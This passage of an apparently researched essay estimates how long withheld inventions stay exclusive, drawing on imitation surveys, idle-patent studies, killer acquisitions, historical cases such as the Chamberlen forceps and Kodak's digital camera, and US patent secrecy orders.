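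The Cold War divided mathematicians for much longer. Borjas and Doran (2012), also summarised by Clancy, describe the school Andrei Kolmogorov built at Moscow State University, where the young Vladimir Arnold solved one of the problems David Hilbert set in 1900. American mathematicians did far less work in the subfields Kolmogorov and Arnold developed than would be expected from the size of American mathematics.

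In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. He had asked everyone in America who might have known how to solve it, without success, and then learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems. The Soviet results may have been less than 20 years old.

Unlike people who make classified discoveries, Soviet mathematicians published their results, and some of these reached the West. This may be why opening the border had mixed effects. American mathematicians cited Soviet papers much more often afterwards, but according to Clancy neither the total number of papers nor the citations to them changed much. Either the most important Soviet ideas had already crossed the border or Americans had found them independently. To find out which, Clancy suggests taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers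 that had not reached the West and counting how many had an American counterpart.

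## Surveys of firms and records of market entry

Competing companies are much less cut off from one another than Soviet and American mathematicians were. They hire each other's engineers, buy from the same suppliers and take each other's products apart. Competitors can therefore copy a company's secret long before anyone rediscovers it independently.

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic study of how fast industrial information reaches rivals, using data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they knew in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked. The firms may not have known about every leak.

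Neither kind of leak ends the exclusive period. In *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2004) point out that a leak only gives rivals the opportunity to imitate, which still takes time and money. Even published information takes years to spread. In a later version of the paper, Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006) found that citations from one company to another's scientific papers peaked after 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for technology. Part of that lag is the time taken to publish the citing work.

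### The cost and time of copying

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) measured how long rivals take to imitate a new product once they start trying. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes their sample of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Rivals had already copied 34 of them, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14. Copying took on average 70 per cent as long as the original development, measured from the start of the imitator's research to the launch of its version, and cost 65 per cent as much.

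The time needed to copy a product varied widely. For about half of the products, the imitator either needed less than 40 per cent of the innovator's time or took longer than the innovator. About one product in seven cost at least as much to copy as to develop. In many of these cases, the innovator had practical know-how that its patents did not describe and that outsiders could not easily get.

How long a firm has a product to itself can depend more on when a rival starts than on how easy the product is to copy. Suppose a product takes five years to develop. A rival that starts on launch day and needs 70 per cent as long, because it can study the finished product, will have its own version three and a half years after launch. A rival that hears of the project 15 months after it began, and starts then, will finish 15 months after launch even if it takes the full five years.

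Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, found that rivals had imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products in the sample within four years of launch. If the chance of imitation was the same each year for products not yet imitated, it was about 20 per cent a year, and the median time to imitation was about three years. The firms thought that patents had delayed the first competitor by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15 per cent.

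Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) covered far more industries in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*. They asked 650 research executives in 130 lines of business how long a firm would typically need to duplicate a competitor's innovation and make an impact on the market with it. The table counts industries by their median answer for unpatented innovations, the category closest to a withheld capability.

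| Unpatented innovation | Up to 1 year | 1 to 3 years | Over 3 years, or not possible in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical product | 85 | 39 | 5 |
| Typical process | 74 | 47 | 8 |
| Major product | 25 | 89 | 15 |
| Major process | 22 | 84 | 23 |

One to three years is far shorter than the medians of 7 to 86 years implied by the counts of independent discovery. An imitator knows the technology works and can often study an example. The executives also estimated how long duplication takes when a firm attempts it, whereas many scientific results have no rival working on them.

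### A century of new products

Records of market entry cover a much longer period than the surveys and do not depend on executives' estimates. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured how long each of 46 major product innovations in the United States was on the market before the first competitors entered. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

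The later figure fits the imitation study fairly well. If the hazard is constant, an average of 3.4 years implies a median of 2.4 years and a 69 per cent chance of competition within four years, compared with the 60 per cent that Mansfield and his colleagues observed.

Agarwal and Gort attribute most of the fall to easier transfer of knowledge and skills between firms, which reduced the first firm's cost advantage, and some of it to the growth of markets. If knowledge now moves more easily between firms, a withheld capability is probably harder to keep secret than it would have been in 1900. Larger markets make a product more attractive to copy, but they attract few imitators to a capability that nobody is selling.

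The 46 products are spread over a century, so each period has only a few, and one unusual product can change a period's average considerably. In a group of eight, a single product that went 80 years without a competitor would account for ten years of the average. The sample consists of major innovations, so it probably leaves out products that failed or that one firm sold quietly to a handful of customers. Including those would probably lengthen the average, because few rivals would have wanted to copy them.

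This study measures time from a product's launch, so if a firm had kept a working product in its laboratory for 15 years before selling it, those years would not count. The data therefore show how long a firm was alone in a market, which can be much shorter than the time it alone had the capability.

### How knowledge leaves a firm

Levin and colleagues also asked how well various methods worked for learning about a rival's technology, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). A firm's own research scored highest, at 4.8 for processes and 5.0 for products. Licensing scored 4.6 for both. Hiring the rival's research staff scored about 4, as did publications and technical meetings, and conversations with the rival's employees scored 3.6.

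The high score for a firm's own research makes it hard to distinguish imitation from rediscovery. The executives were rating research as a way to learn what a competitor had done, so the firm already knew there was something to find. Its success may have depended on that knowledge even if it did all the technical work itself.

Most methods worked about equally well for products and processes. The exception was reverse engineering, which scored 4.8 for products and 4.1 for processes. Copying a process is also harder to detect. Mansfield found American firms reluctant to send process technology abroad, partly because they could not easily tell whether a foreign firm was illegally using it. Other firms may therefore already be using some processes that their owners believe are secret.

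The average score for hiring hides large differences between industries. In a group of 43 industries, hiring a rival's researchers scored 5.1, the highest of any method of learning about its processes. In another group of 19 it scored 2.4, the lowest of any method. In some industries a departing engineer apparently takes little that a rival can use, although Harshaw lost its exclusive hold on the 17-inch crystal within months of its former employees setting up a competitor.

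Engineers can also pass on know-how without changing jobs. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988) covers 11 American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap. Staff at ten of them regularly exchanged know-how with other firms, sometimes including direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would call an acquaintance at another company. The acquaintance would help if the information did not seem vital to their own company, and would expect help in return later. Some firms trained competitors' workers for free.

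Suppliers and customers also spread news. Equipment suppliers visited the mills to sell, repair and advise, and they quickly spotted modified machines and told the rest of the industry. Customers asked for tours to check quality. The eleventh firm, Quanex, allowed no plant visits and believed that this protected its know-how.

One minimill kept its method of rolling an unusual steel shape secret for several years. Because no other minimill could make the shape, the firm earned an extra $140 a ton, at a time when ordinary wire rod cost about $284 a ton to produce. The advantage apparently ended when the firm's production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting.

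Engineers hold back what they consider vital, which suggests that a firm's most valuable secrets last longer than the know-how its engineers trade. But engineers can misjudge what is vital, as the staff who gave away the rolling method did. A firm that relies on its employees' discretion therefore has to tell more people how valuable a secret is and why.

### How much firms rely on secrecy

In the survey by Levin and colleagues, executives rated secrecy above patents for protecting processes (4.3 to 3.5) but below patents for protecting products (3.6 to 4.3). They rated lead time, the advantage of being first, above both. Firms want customers to know about a new product, so keeping it secret is difficult and usually undesirable.

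Eleven years later, secrecy seemed to have become much more important. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, surveyed 1,478 American industrial laboratories in 1994. Respondents judged secrecy and lead time each effective for just over half of their product innovations, and ranked secrecy first for processes. Among the 33 industries that could be compared with the earlier survey, the number in which secrecy was one of the top two methods of protection rose from none to 24 for products and from 12 to 31 for processes.

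Cohen and colleagues could not explain the change, but they give two reasons to doubt that it came from differences in how the two surveys worded their questions. Respondents to a 1995 government pilot survey, which used a scale like the older survey's, also ranked secrecy just behind lead time. When Japanese firms answered the same questions as the American laboratories, they rated secrecy the least effective of the main methods.

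Neither survey shows how long secrets last, so the ratings cannot provide a hazard rate. A firm might call secrecy effective because it hid a product for 18 months before launch and gave the firm a head start, or because it had protected a furnace design for 30 years. Cohen and colleagues note that firms may use secrecy before a launch and then switch to patents or marketing.

When firms can patent an invention, they usually do. Mansfield reports that drug and chemical firms patented more than 80 per cent of their patentable inventions. Car makers patented about 60 per cent, although they said they would have developed all their recent inventions without patents. Some firms choose not to patent because they fear that disclosing an invention will help competitors. The 1994 survey asked laboratories about the latest invention they had chosen not to patent, and 24 per cent gave disclosure as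 their main reason.

Most patent applicants also decline extra secrecy when they can choose it. Under a rule introduced in 2000, the American patent office publishes applications after 18 months, but American applicants who seek no foreign patent can ask to be exempted. In the rule's first five years, about 85 per cent of the successful applicants who had this choice let the office publish. Small American inventors were hardly more likely than large companies to choose secrecy, and only one of their 198 most-cited patents had been kept secret until it was granted. Early publication can help inventors attract investors and licensees. But these figures cover only people who applied for patents, and a firm that wants to keep a process hidden for decades would not apply.

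### Inventions that nobody is selling

The firms in these studies were selling their inventions or preparing to, and both expose information. When a firm withholds a product from sale, no customers can take it apart and no advertisements describe it. If the firm also stops using the invention, equipment suppliers won't see modified machines, and engineers have less reason to discuss it with colleagues elsewhere. Rivals can still hire people who remember the work, read any patent the firm took out, or do the research themselves.

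Of the figures from firms, Mansfield's 12 to 18 months comes closest to describing a withheld capability, because it concerns decisions made before there was anything to sell. But a firm developing a product may alert rivals by recruiting specialists, ordering machinery or consulting customers. A firm that has shelved an invention doesn't need to do any of these things, so news of it might take much longer to get out, or never get out at all.

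The difference could be large. In the earlier invented example of a firm whose competitors could take its product apart, the median was about 15 months. If the firm never sold the product, the only remaining hazards would be leaks and independent rediscovery, which total 0.07 a year, and the median would rise to almost ten years. A process in daily use would probably fall in between, because suppliers, visitors and staff would still see it.

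## Inventions that firms shelved or suppressed

A firm shelves an invention when it has a working version and leaves it unused. Shelving is suppression when the firm does it to protect something else, usually a product it already sells. Outsiders rarely see the managers' reasons. An unused invention may threaten an old product, but it may also cost too much to make or have no buyers.

A firm that buys a patent and shelves it, as in popular stories of suppression, can stop anyone else from using the invention, now usually until 20 years after filing. It can't keep the invention secret, because patents are public. The US Supreme Court accepted in 1908 that owners could leave patents unused, and American law still lets them sue infringers over inventions they neither use nor license, as Walsh, Lee and Jung explain in *Win, lose or draw?* (2016).

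In practice, patents often lapse before their 20-year term ends, which frees others to use the invention. Owners have to pay renewal fees to keep a patent in force, and the legal scholar Richard Gruner notes that they abandon most American patents. A firm that wants to suppress an invention for the full term has to keep paying for a patent that earns it nothing directly.

### How often firms leave patents unused

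PatVal, the first large European survey to ask inventors what became of their patents, found that owners neither used nor licensed about 36 per cent of them. Owners had filed roughly half of those unused patents to block competitors.

*Used, blocking and sleeping patents* (Torrisi, Gambardella and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of inventors in 20 European countries, Israel, the United States and Japan about European patent applications dating from 2003 to 2005. More than 23,000 replied, about a fifth of those contacted. Companies had put 60.6 per cent of their patents to some commercial use. Another 26.3 per cent were in "strategic non-use", meaning they were idle and the inventor rated blocking competitors as an important reason for filing. The remaining 13.1 per cent were "sleeping" patents, which were idle but had no important blocking motive.

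By this count, two-thirds of idle patents are strategic, but a firm may file a patent partly to block rivals and then leave it idle because the invention disappoints. Walsh and colleagues therefore asked inventors why their patents were idle. They surveyed American inventors whose employers had sought patents in Europe, Japan and the United States, and received 1,739 usable replies from inventors at firms. Four to seven years after application, 45 per cent of the patents were idle.

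The most common reason, given for 48 per cent of the idle patents, was that the firm was still exploring commercial uses. Inventors could give several reasons. For 38 per cent of the idle patents, they cited blocking other firms or stopping them from inventing around another patent, and for 6 per cent they cited only reasons of this kind. Of all patents, used and unused, 17 per cent were idle at least partly to block rivals and 3 per cent were idle purely for that purpose.

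Estimates of the share of idle patents that are strategic therefore range from 6 to 67 per cent, depending on the survey question. The lower figures are better evidence about suppression because they are based on why a patent went unused, not why it was filed. Walsh and colleagues found that firms were using 59 per cent of the patents they had filed with a strong blocking motive. However, inventors may not know their managers' reasons. In the larger survey, Torrisi and colleagues could not use about 40 per cent of the company replies because inventors skipped a question about use or answered "don't know". Such answers were more common in large firms.

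In the 1930s AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, reviewed more than 9,000 of its own patents and found that it had commercialised almost half. It classed about 70 per cent of the rest as failures and 30 per cent as still promising. If the audit is right, AT&T shelved far more inventions because they had disappointed than because it wanted to suppress them, even though it had a monopoly to protect.

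None of these surveys can be used to estimate a hazard rate, because each covered its patents at only one point in time and nobody checked later how many of the idle ones had come into use.

### Buying a rival's project to end it

A firm can also suppress someone else's invention by buying it. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies, before and after any change of owner. They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug on sale or in development that treated the same kind of condition by the same biological mechanism.

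In a typical year, 17.5 per cent of acquired projects without an overlap showed some sign of further development, compared with 13.4 per cent of overlapping projects. If buyers who meant to kill a project never developed it, and all other buyers developed overlapping projects at the 17.5 per cent rate, then 23.4 per cent of the overlapping purchases must have been killer acquisitions, because reducing 17.5 by 23.4 per cent gives 13.4. Overlapping projects made up 22.7 per cent of acquisitions, so killer acquisitions were 5.3 per cent of the total, or about 46 a year. Using the development rate of projects that nobody bought as the baseline raises the estimate from 5.3 to 7.4 per cent.

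The calculation uses a difference in averages as evidence of motive, so other explanations need to be considered. The overlapping projects had been progressing normally before the sale and did not fetch lower prices, which suggests that buyers were not picking up failing projects cheaply. Only 22 per cent of the inventors moved to the acquiring firm, so buyers were probably not after the staff. The overlapping purchases also clustered just below the price at which American firms must notify the competition authorities, which suggests that buyers wanted to avoid scrutiny.

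One example is Synacthen, a synthetic competitor to Acthar, a drug for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. Questcor, which had a monopoly with Acthar, bought the American development rights to Synacthen in 2013 and did not develop it. Synacthen was not a secret, since doctors in Europe had been prescribing it for decades. American patients went without it because Questcor owned the rights.

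Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues (2024), in *Ex-post evaluation*, looked for individual cases of shelving for the European Commission. Of 3,193 pharmaceutical deals from 2014 to 2018 with enough public information, 240 brought together closely competing projects. In 89 of those, one project then stopped without a clear technical or safety reason. Those 89 are just under 3 per cent of the 3,193 deals, but the study defined overlap narrowly and included licences and research agreements as well as takeovers. The team examined many of the 89 individually but could not establish the motive from public evidence.

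Most of these projects were unfinished drugs, and many would have failed in trials anyway. The figures show that firms pay to stop competing inventions, but they include more abandoned attempts than withheld capabilities.

### Four documented cases

Historical cases give what the surveys lack, which is dates. The table sets out the three clocks for four capabilities that definitely worked.

| Capability and holder | First working version | Outsiders knew of it | Second holder | Public could get it |
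|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetric forceps, Chamberlen family | Between about 1600 and 1630 | 1670 at the latest | 1720s | 1733 |
| Magnetic answering machine, Bell Laboratories | Early 1935 | 1937 for the recorder | Others had magnetic recorders first | 1953 in the United States |
| Digital camera, Kodak | December 1975 | December 1978 | 1988 at the latest | About 1990 |
| Naming strangers from photographs, Google | 2011 or earlier | 2011 | 2016 at the latest | 2016 in Russia |

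The Chamberlens were a family of surgeons and physicians who fled from France to England in 1569. One of them, probably Peter Chamberlen the elder, devised forceps that could deliver a living child from an obstructed birth, at a time when other surgeons often had to kill the child to save the mother. The family used the forceps in paid practice for several generations without showing them to anyone. According to tradition, they carried them in a large gilded box and blindfolded the patient.

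In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen tried to sell the method in Paris. The obstetrician François Mauriceau tested him on a woman whose pelvis was severely deformed. Chamberlen failed, the woman died, and the sale fell through. He later sold something to practitioners in Amsterdam, who guarded it as a valuable secret. When two Dutch physicians bought and published it in 1753, it turned out to be a simple lever, so either Chamberlen had cheated his customers or they had passed on the wrong instrument.

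By the 1720s English practitioners outside the Chamberlen family were using forceps, and the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn had shown his own two-bladed instrument in Paris. Edmund Chapman published a description of forceps in 1733. Historians do not know whether the English users learned from the last Chamberlens or worked it out themselves. Either way, the exclusive period lasted about a century. There was always demand for the instrument, but outsiders lacked the know-how. Very few people knew the secret at any one time, the family employed nobody who could leave with it, and competing surgeons worked alone, with no journals to compare attempts in.

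#### Bell Laboratories and magnetic recording

Early in 1935 Clarence Hickman, an engineer at AT&T's research arm, Bell Laboratories, had a machine in his office that answered his telephone and recorded messages on magnetic tape. *Bell Labs and Centralized Innovation*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts the historian Mark Clark's finding from the company's archives that AT&T ordered the laboratories to stop research on magnetic tape soon after Hickman demonstrated the machine. Managers feared that people would use the telephone less if their calls might be recorded. They thought business customers would worry that a recorded remark could undo a written contract, and by one internal estimate about two-thirds of calls were obscene, indecent or ethically dubious.

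The managers' own memoranda are good evidence of a motive to suppress. But Hickman published an article on recording sound on magnetic tape in a Bell journal in 1937, so Gizmodo's popular account overstates the suppression when it describes his research as concealed for more than sixty years. His laboratory notebook went unread for that long, until Clark came across it.

Magnetic recording was also known outside Bell. A Danish telephone engineer, Valdemar Poulsen, had invented it in 1898. According to *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections* (1995), the American company set up to make his machine probably sold no more than 170 wire recorders, despite good publicity and considerable investment. The BBC was using a steel-band recorder by 1931. In August 1935, a few months after Hickman's machine was working, the German company AEG showed its Magnetophon at the Berlin Radio Show. The Computer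 History Museum's *1935* describes the Magnetophon's coated plastic tape as much cheaper than steel and better in sound.

American soldiers brought Magnetophons home after the war. The National Film and Sound Archive's *Magnetic recording timeline* dates the first American demonstration to 1946 and the first American-made tape recorder, from Ampex, to 1948. That two-year gap is consistent with how long research executives told Levin and colleagues it takes to copy a major product. AT&T's decision did not prevent anyone else from developing the technology.

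AT&T was much more successful at keeping answering machines off its lines, which it did through rules. From 1936 it offered call forwarding to live operators instead. It also forbade customers to use other companies' machines, according to Recording History's *AT&T's Response*. After 1945 the federal regulator overrode the restriction on long-distance lines, but AT&T encouraged its local companies to keep tight limits. In a 1951 case before the California Public Utilities Commission, Pacific Telephone argued that its tariff prohibited an answering device called the Tele-Magnet, although the device needed no wired connection to the telephone.

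The first magnetic answering machines reached the American market in 1953, 18 years after Hickman's. Writers who give the delay as almost fifty years are counting to the 1980s, when the machines became common in homes. The know-how was available throughout, but the market lacked permission to connect the machines and, judging from Poulsen's American sales, enough customers. Clark himself attributed the slow growth of magnetic recording in the United States to social and economic factors.

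#### Kodak's digital camera

Steven Sasson, an engineer at Kodak, took the first picture with his digital camera in December 1975. The camera weighed about eight pounds, recorded 10,000 black-and-white pixels, and took 23 seconds to store an image on a cassette. Sasson later recalled that managers found it cute but told him not to talk about it. Kodak earned most of its money from film, so it had reason to be wary.

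Kodak nevertheless patented the camera, and from the end of 1978 anyone could read how it worked. Fuji showed a digital camera with a removable memory card in 1988, and other companies were selling digital cameras by about 1990. Kodak followed in 1991 with a professional model that cost more than a car. Its exclusive period therefore lasted at most 13 years. The period was shorter if much cruder digital cameras count, because in early 1975 American hobbyists could read how to build one that plugged into a home computer.

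Kodak's competitors needed sensors with a hundred times as many pixels as Sasson's, cheap memory and customers with computers. They did not need Kodak's knowledge, and Sasson had bought his sensor from another company. When managers asked him how long digital cameras would take to compete with film, he extrapolated from the progress of computer chips and answered 15 to 20 years, which was about right. Kodak meanwhile kept developing sensors and made one with more than a million pixels in 1986. It hurt itself by being slow to sell to consumers in the 1990s, but the public would have waited most of those 15 years whatever Kodak did.

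#### Naming strangers from a photograph

In May 2011 Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, said that the company had built face recognition technology but decided not to release it because others might misuse it. Facebook had similar technology. The journalist Kashmir Hill reported that in early 2017 a Facebook engineer demonstrated a phone, strapped to a baseball cap, that spoke the names of the people he looked at. Both companies had very large collections of labelled photographs, and both said they held back for fear of the consequences. This case therefore resembles the withholding of dangerous AI models more closely than the other three do.

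Smaller companies ended the withholding. In February 2016 a Russian firm, NTechLab, launched FindFace, which let anyone match a photograph of a stranger to profiles on the social network VK. In the United States, a start-up later called Clearview AI collected about three billion photographs from websites and sold searches to the police. Clearview also kept quiet about what it could do, and most people first heard of it from Hill's report in the *New York Times* in January 2020. By Clearview's own count, more than 600 law-enforcement agencies had started using its service in the previous year. The service never became available to the general public.

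Google's exclusive period therefore lasted at most five years from Schmidt's remark, and probably less, because Facebook may have caught up before NTechLab did. Academic and company researchers had been publishing better methods throughout, and in 2014 Facebook's team described a system that matched faces almost as accurately as people do. The photographs were online, and police demand was strong. Google and Facebook had declined to take the legal and reputational risk, so the capability stayed unreleased until a developer with less to lose had the same tools.

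### Suppression stories that do not hold up

In the best-known legend, oil companies bought and shelved the design for a carburettor that would let an ordinary car travel 200 miles on a gallon of petrol. The legend goes back to Charles Nelson Pogue, a Canadian inventor who received three American patents between 1930 and 1936 for devices that vaporised fuel before it entered the engine. Newspapers reported around 200 miles per gallon, but nobody demonstrated this under controlled conditions.

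Pogue's patents are still public, and the last expired in 1953. Any manufacturer has been free to build the device since then, but none has shown that it works. None is likely to, because a petrol engine in good order already burns nearly all its fuel and loses most of the energy as heat. If 3 per cent of the fuel goes unburned, perfect vaporisation would improve a car's mileage from 25 miles per gallon to just under 26.

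The light-bulb story is much better documented. In December 1924 the world's leading manufacturers, including Osram and Philips, formed a cartel called Phoebus. They agreed that household bulbs should last 1,000 hours, tested one another's products and fined members whose bulbs differed too much from that standard. The historian Markus Krajewski found records showing that the average life of members' bulbs fell from 1,800 hours in 1926 to about 1,200 by 1934. The cartel broke down when the Second World War began.

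Those records establish that the members agreed to shorten the life of bulbs, but not that anyone hid an everlasting one. A filament lasts longer if it runs cooler, but it gives less light for the same electricity. A bulb in a fire station in Livermore, California, has been burning since 1901 at about four watts, too dim to read by. The British competition authority examined the cartel in 1951 and accepted 1,000 hours as a reasonable compromise between the price of bulbs and the price of power. The members may also have wanted extra sales. However, every manufacturer knew how to make a longer-lasting bulb, so Phoebus restricted a product rather than withholding a capability.

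### Which cases enter the record

Historians know about the forceps and Hickman's machine partly because both stayed out of use for a long time and then came to light. Other cases are rarely recorded. If a firm shelves an invention and a competitor launches the same thing six months later, the firm just looks slow and nobody describes it as suppression. There is also nothing to write about when the secret never comes out.

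The second possibility is plausible. In 1813 the occupants of a house in Essex that had belonged to the Chamberlens found several pairs of the family's forceps under an attic floor. If nobody else had made forceps in the meantime, people would have first learned of them from this chance find, after nearly two centuries. Clark's discovery of the memoranda also depended on AT&T keeping its files and a historian thinking to look.

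If historians record only the inventions that emerged late, their records cannot show how long suppression typically lasts. In one hypothetical set of 100 suppressed inventions, competitors overtake 60 within two years, 25 emerge after 10 to 50 years, and 15 never emerge, so the median duration is under two years. In a second set of 100, competitors overtake 15, the same 25 emerge late, and 60 never emerge, so the median invention stays secret forever. Historians would record the same 25 cases from either set, however carefully they dated them.

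The patent surveys largely avoid this problem because the researchers chose which inventions to study before they knew what had happened to them. AT&T's audit did the same for the company's own patents. Nobody has a comparable list of inventions that firms chose not to patent.

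## State secrecy: patent secrecy orders and classified discoveries

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can forbid inventors to disclose what they have described in a patent application. The applications stay hidden, but the office releases the number of secrecy orders each year in response to freedom-of-information requests. Intelligence agencies and the military have also kept many discoveries secret without involving the patent office, and for a few of those, historians know when an outsider made the same discovery.

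### How a secrecy order works

The patent office screens applications against a secret list of sensitive subjects. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes a 1971 version that included chemical weapons, solar panels and inflatable boats. If a defence agency decides that publication would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order. It then does not publish the application or grant a patent, even if the invention qualifies for one.

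The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* limits each order to one year, but the patent office must renew it whenever the agency that requested it confirms that the national interest still requires secrecy. The law sets no limit on the number of renewals. Wartime orders last until one year after hostilities end, and orders during a declared national emergency last until six months after the emergency ends. The emergency President Truman declared in 1950 kept orders in force without yearly renewal until 1979.

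An inventor who breaks a secrecy order can lose the patent and any claim to compensation. Under the U.S. Code, deliberate disclosure also carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. This penalty applies only to people who know about the order, so someone who independently makes the same invention without knowing about the order can publish or sell it. An order therefore discourages leaks and stops the inventor from releasing the invention, but it doesn't prevent rediscovery.

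Some secrecy orders may also cover inventions that are already public, because American law lets inventors apply for a patent up to a year after publishing their work. Nestor argues that a 2013 change to patent law made this more likely.

Inventors can petition the patent office to lift a secrecy order and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor thinks they are unlikely to succeed, because they may not know why an agency objected to their invention. They can also claim compensation. The agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and inventors can sue for the rest, but a congressional committee concluded in 1980 that this right was "more illusory than real".

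Publicity and lawsuits have occasionally worked better. In 1978 the NSA restricted the Phasorphone, a device that disguises voices on phone calls, with a secrecy order. It lifted the order some months later, after the inventors went to the press. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who had invented a defence against heat-seeking missiles, spent five years unsuccessfully appealing their secrecy orders. They sued in 2014, and the government settled before trial, lifting the orders and paying them $63,000.

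### Eleven thousand wartime orders

In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied a much larger secrecy programme that preceded the Act. Between July 1940 and the summer of 1945, the patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. In fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, it placed more than half of all applications under secrecy orders at the height of the war.

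Any one of four reviewing agencies could trigger an order, but all four had to agree before the patent office could lift it, which took two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that reviewers naturally tended to "play it safe" and leave orders in place. Of 4,837 orders in the files of the government's wartime research office, only 311 have a note saying they were lifted individually.

At the end of August 1945, officials agreed to give the agencies 90 days to name the inventions they wanted to keep secret. The patent office lifted all the other orders on 30 November. By the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, most of them on nuclear energy. For most of the war an order had little chance of ending, and then nearly all ended within months. Anyone who in 1943 had extrapolated from the yearly rate at which orders were ending would have expected most of these inventions to stay secret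 for decades.

Two patent applications on cryptographic devices, one of them dating from 1936, stayed secret until the patent office granted the patents in 2000.

#### The mass lifting as an experiment

Gross wanted to know how secrecy affected later inventors. He could not just compare secret patents with ordinary ones, because officials had picked the more important inventions to keep secret. Patents that had been secret later received 2.6 more citations than others from the same field and year, when the average was 4.6, so that comparison would have suggested that secrecy made inventions more influential.

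Gross used the mass lifting of secrecy orders to address this problem. Because most orders ended at about the same time, an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years and one from the spring of 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared each year's secret patents with ordinary patents from the same field and year, and checked whether the early secret patents did worse relative to these than the late ones did. If officials chose inventions in the same way throughout the war, any difference should come from the length of secrecy.

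The officials who reviewed applications may not have been entirely consistent. The share of reviewed applications that they ordered secret rose from about 25 per cent in 1941 to 40 per cent in 1945. If they had lowered their standards, the later secret patents would have been less important on average, and Gross's method would understate the harm from long secrecy. As a further check, Gross looked at applications that officials had reviewed but not ordered secret, and found no such difference between early and late filings.

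#### Tracking new words

To find out whether the orders had kept technology out of public view, Gross tracked new vocabulary. He identified 1,143 word stems, such as "radar", that first appeared in a patent title during the programme, nearly 100 of them in secret patents. He measured how often each stem appeared between 1935 and 1955 in the text of patents that had never been secret and in books that Google has scanned.

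Before 1945, word stems from secret patents were no more common in either collection than other new stems. Their use jumped in 1945 and stayed higher for at least ten years. The use of stems from applications that officials had reviewed but not made secret did not jump. The timing suggests that secrecy had limited the use of the words, although the patent secrecy orders were not the only restriction. Many inventors also worked on military projects with their own secrecy rules, which the government relaxed at about the same time.

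This evidence concerns what the American public could read, and a foreign laboratory could have had the same technology under another name. Germany had working radar before the war began and called it *Funkmess*. A search for "radar" in published books would have found almost nothing in 1942, even though both sides were using radar. Words in print can therefore help to date public disclosure, but not the end of the exclusive period.

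Inventions took time to reach the market after their secrecy orders were lifted. Gross searched the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms. About 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents were in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents were in the 1944 or 1946 editions. By the 1949 edition the difference had disappeared. Chemicals from secret patents therefore caught up between a few months and about four years after the mass lifting of orders, though other manufacturers may have been selling some of them before Du Pont did.

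### The cost to later inventors

Gross compared secret patents filed in 1945 with those filed in 1940, adjusting for general differences between the two years. Among firms without contracts from the wartime research office, the 1945 patents were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited later and received about 1.65 times as many citations. Gross found no such effect for contractors' patents, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with other military suppliers.

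The difference came mainly from patents filed three or four years after the secret one, and it faded in later years. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions. An earlier draft, *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross 2019), estimated that new terms from secret patents took more than 20 years to catch up with other new terms. On either measure, inventors eventually returned to the ideas.

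Firms that had received many secrecy orders in a field were less likely to patent in that field after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small firms and those without government contracts. Firms may have switched from patents to trade secrets, but large firms would have found that easier, so Gross thinks the affected firms instead did less research in those fields. If he is right, secrecy orders also reduced the number of people who might have rediscovered other secret inventions in the same field.

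de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, looked for the same effect in peacetime. They found 2,542 patents, filed between 1982 and 2000, whose owners had been under a secrecy order that the office later lifted. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so the researchers went one step back, to the older public patents on which each secret invention had built. They matched these with similar older patents that had led to an ordinary invention instead. Both groups had received the same number of citations up to the year the order began.

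While the orders were in force, the older patents behind secret inventions received on average 1.35 fewer citations than the comparison patents. The researchers report this as a 41 per cent reduction, relative to the average of 3.31 across both groups. Relative to the comparison group alone, the reduction is about 36 per cent, and a different statistical model gives 29 per cent. The shortfall did not close after the orders ended, and including the next five years raises the main estimate to 45 per cent.

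These results cover orders that lasted at least three years. At the time, the patent office published nothing until it granted a patent, which typically took almost two years, so a short order hardly delayed disclosure. When the researchers repeated the analysis for orders of less than a year, the effect disappeared, as expected if secrecy was the cause. Citations also fell among companies that did no research for the Department of Defense. These companies had less reason to expect a secrecy order, so their citations probably didn't fall just because they were hiding follow-on work.

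If outsiders had quickly rediscovered the secret inventions, they could have built on them as usual, and the shortfall should have been small. Both studies therefore suggest that outsiders did not rediscover many of these inventions for several years. But citations to an older patent come from every kind of work that builds on it, including work unrelated to the secret invention, so they cannot be converted into a yearly chance of rediscovery.

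### How rarely officials lift an order

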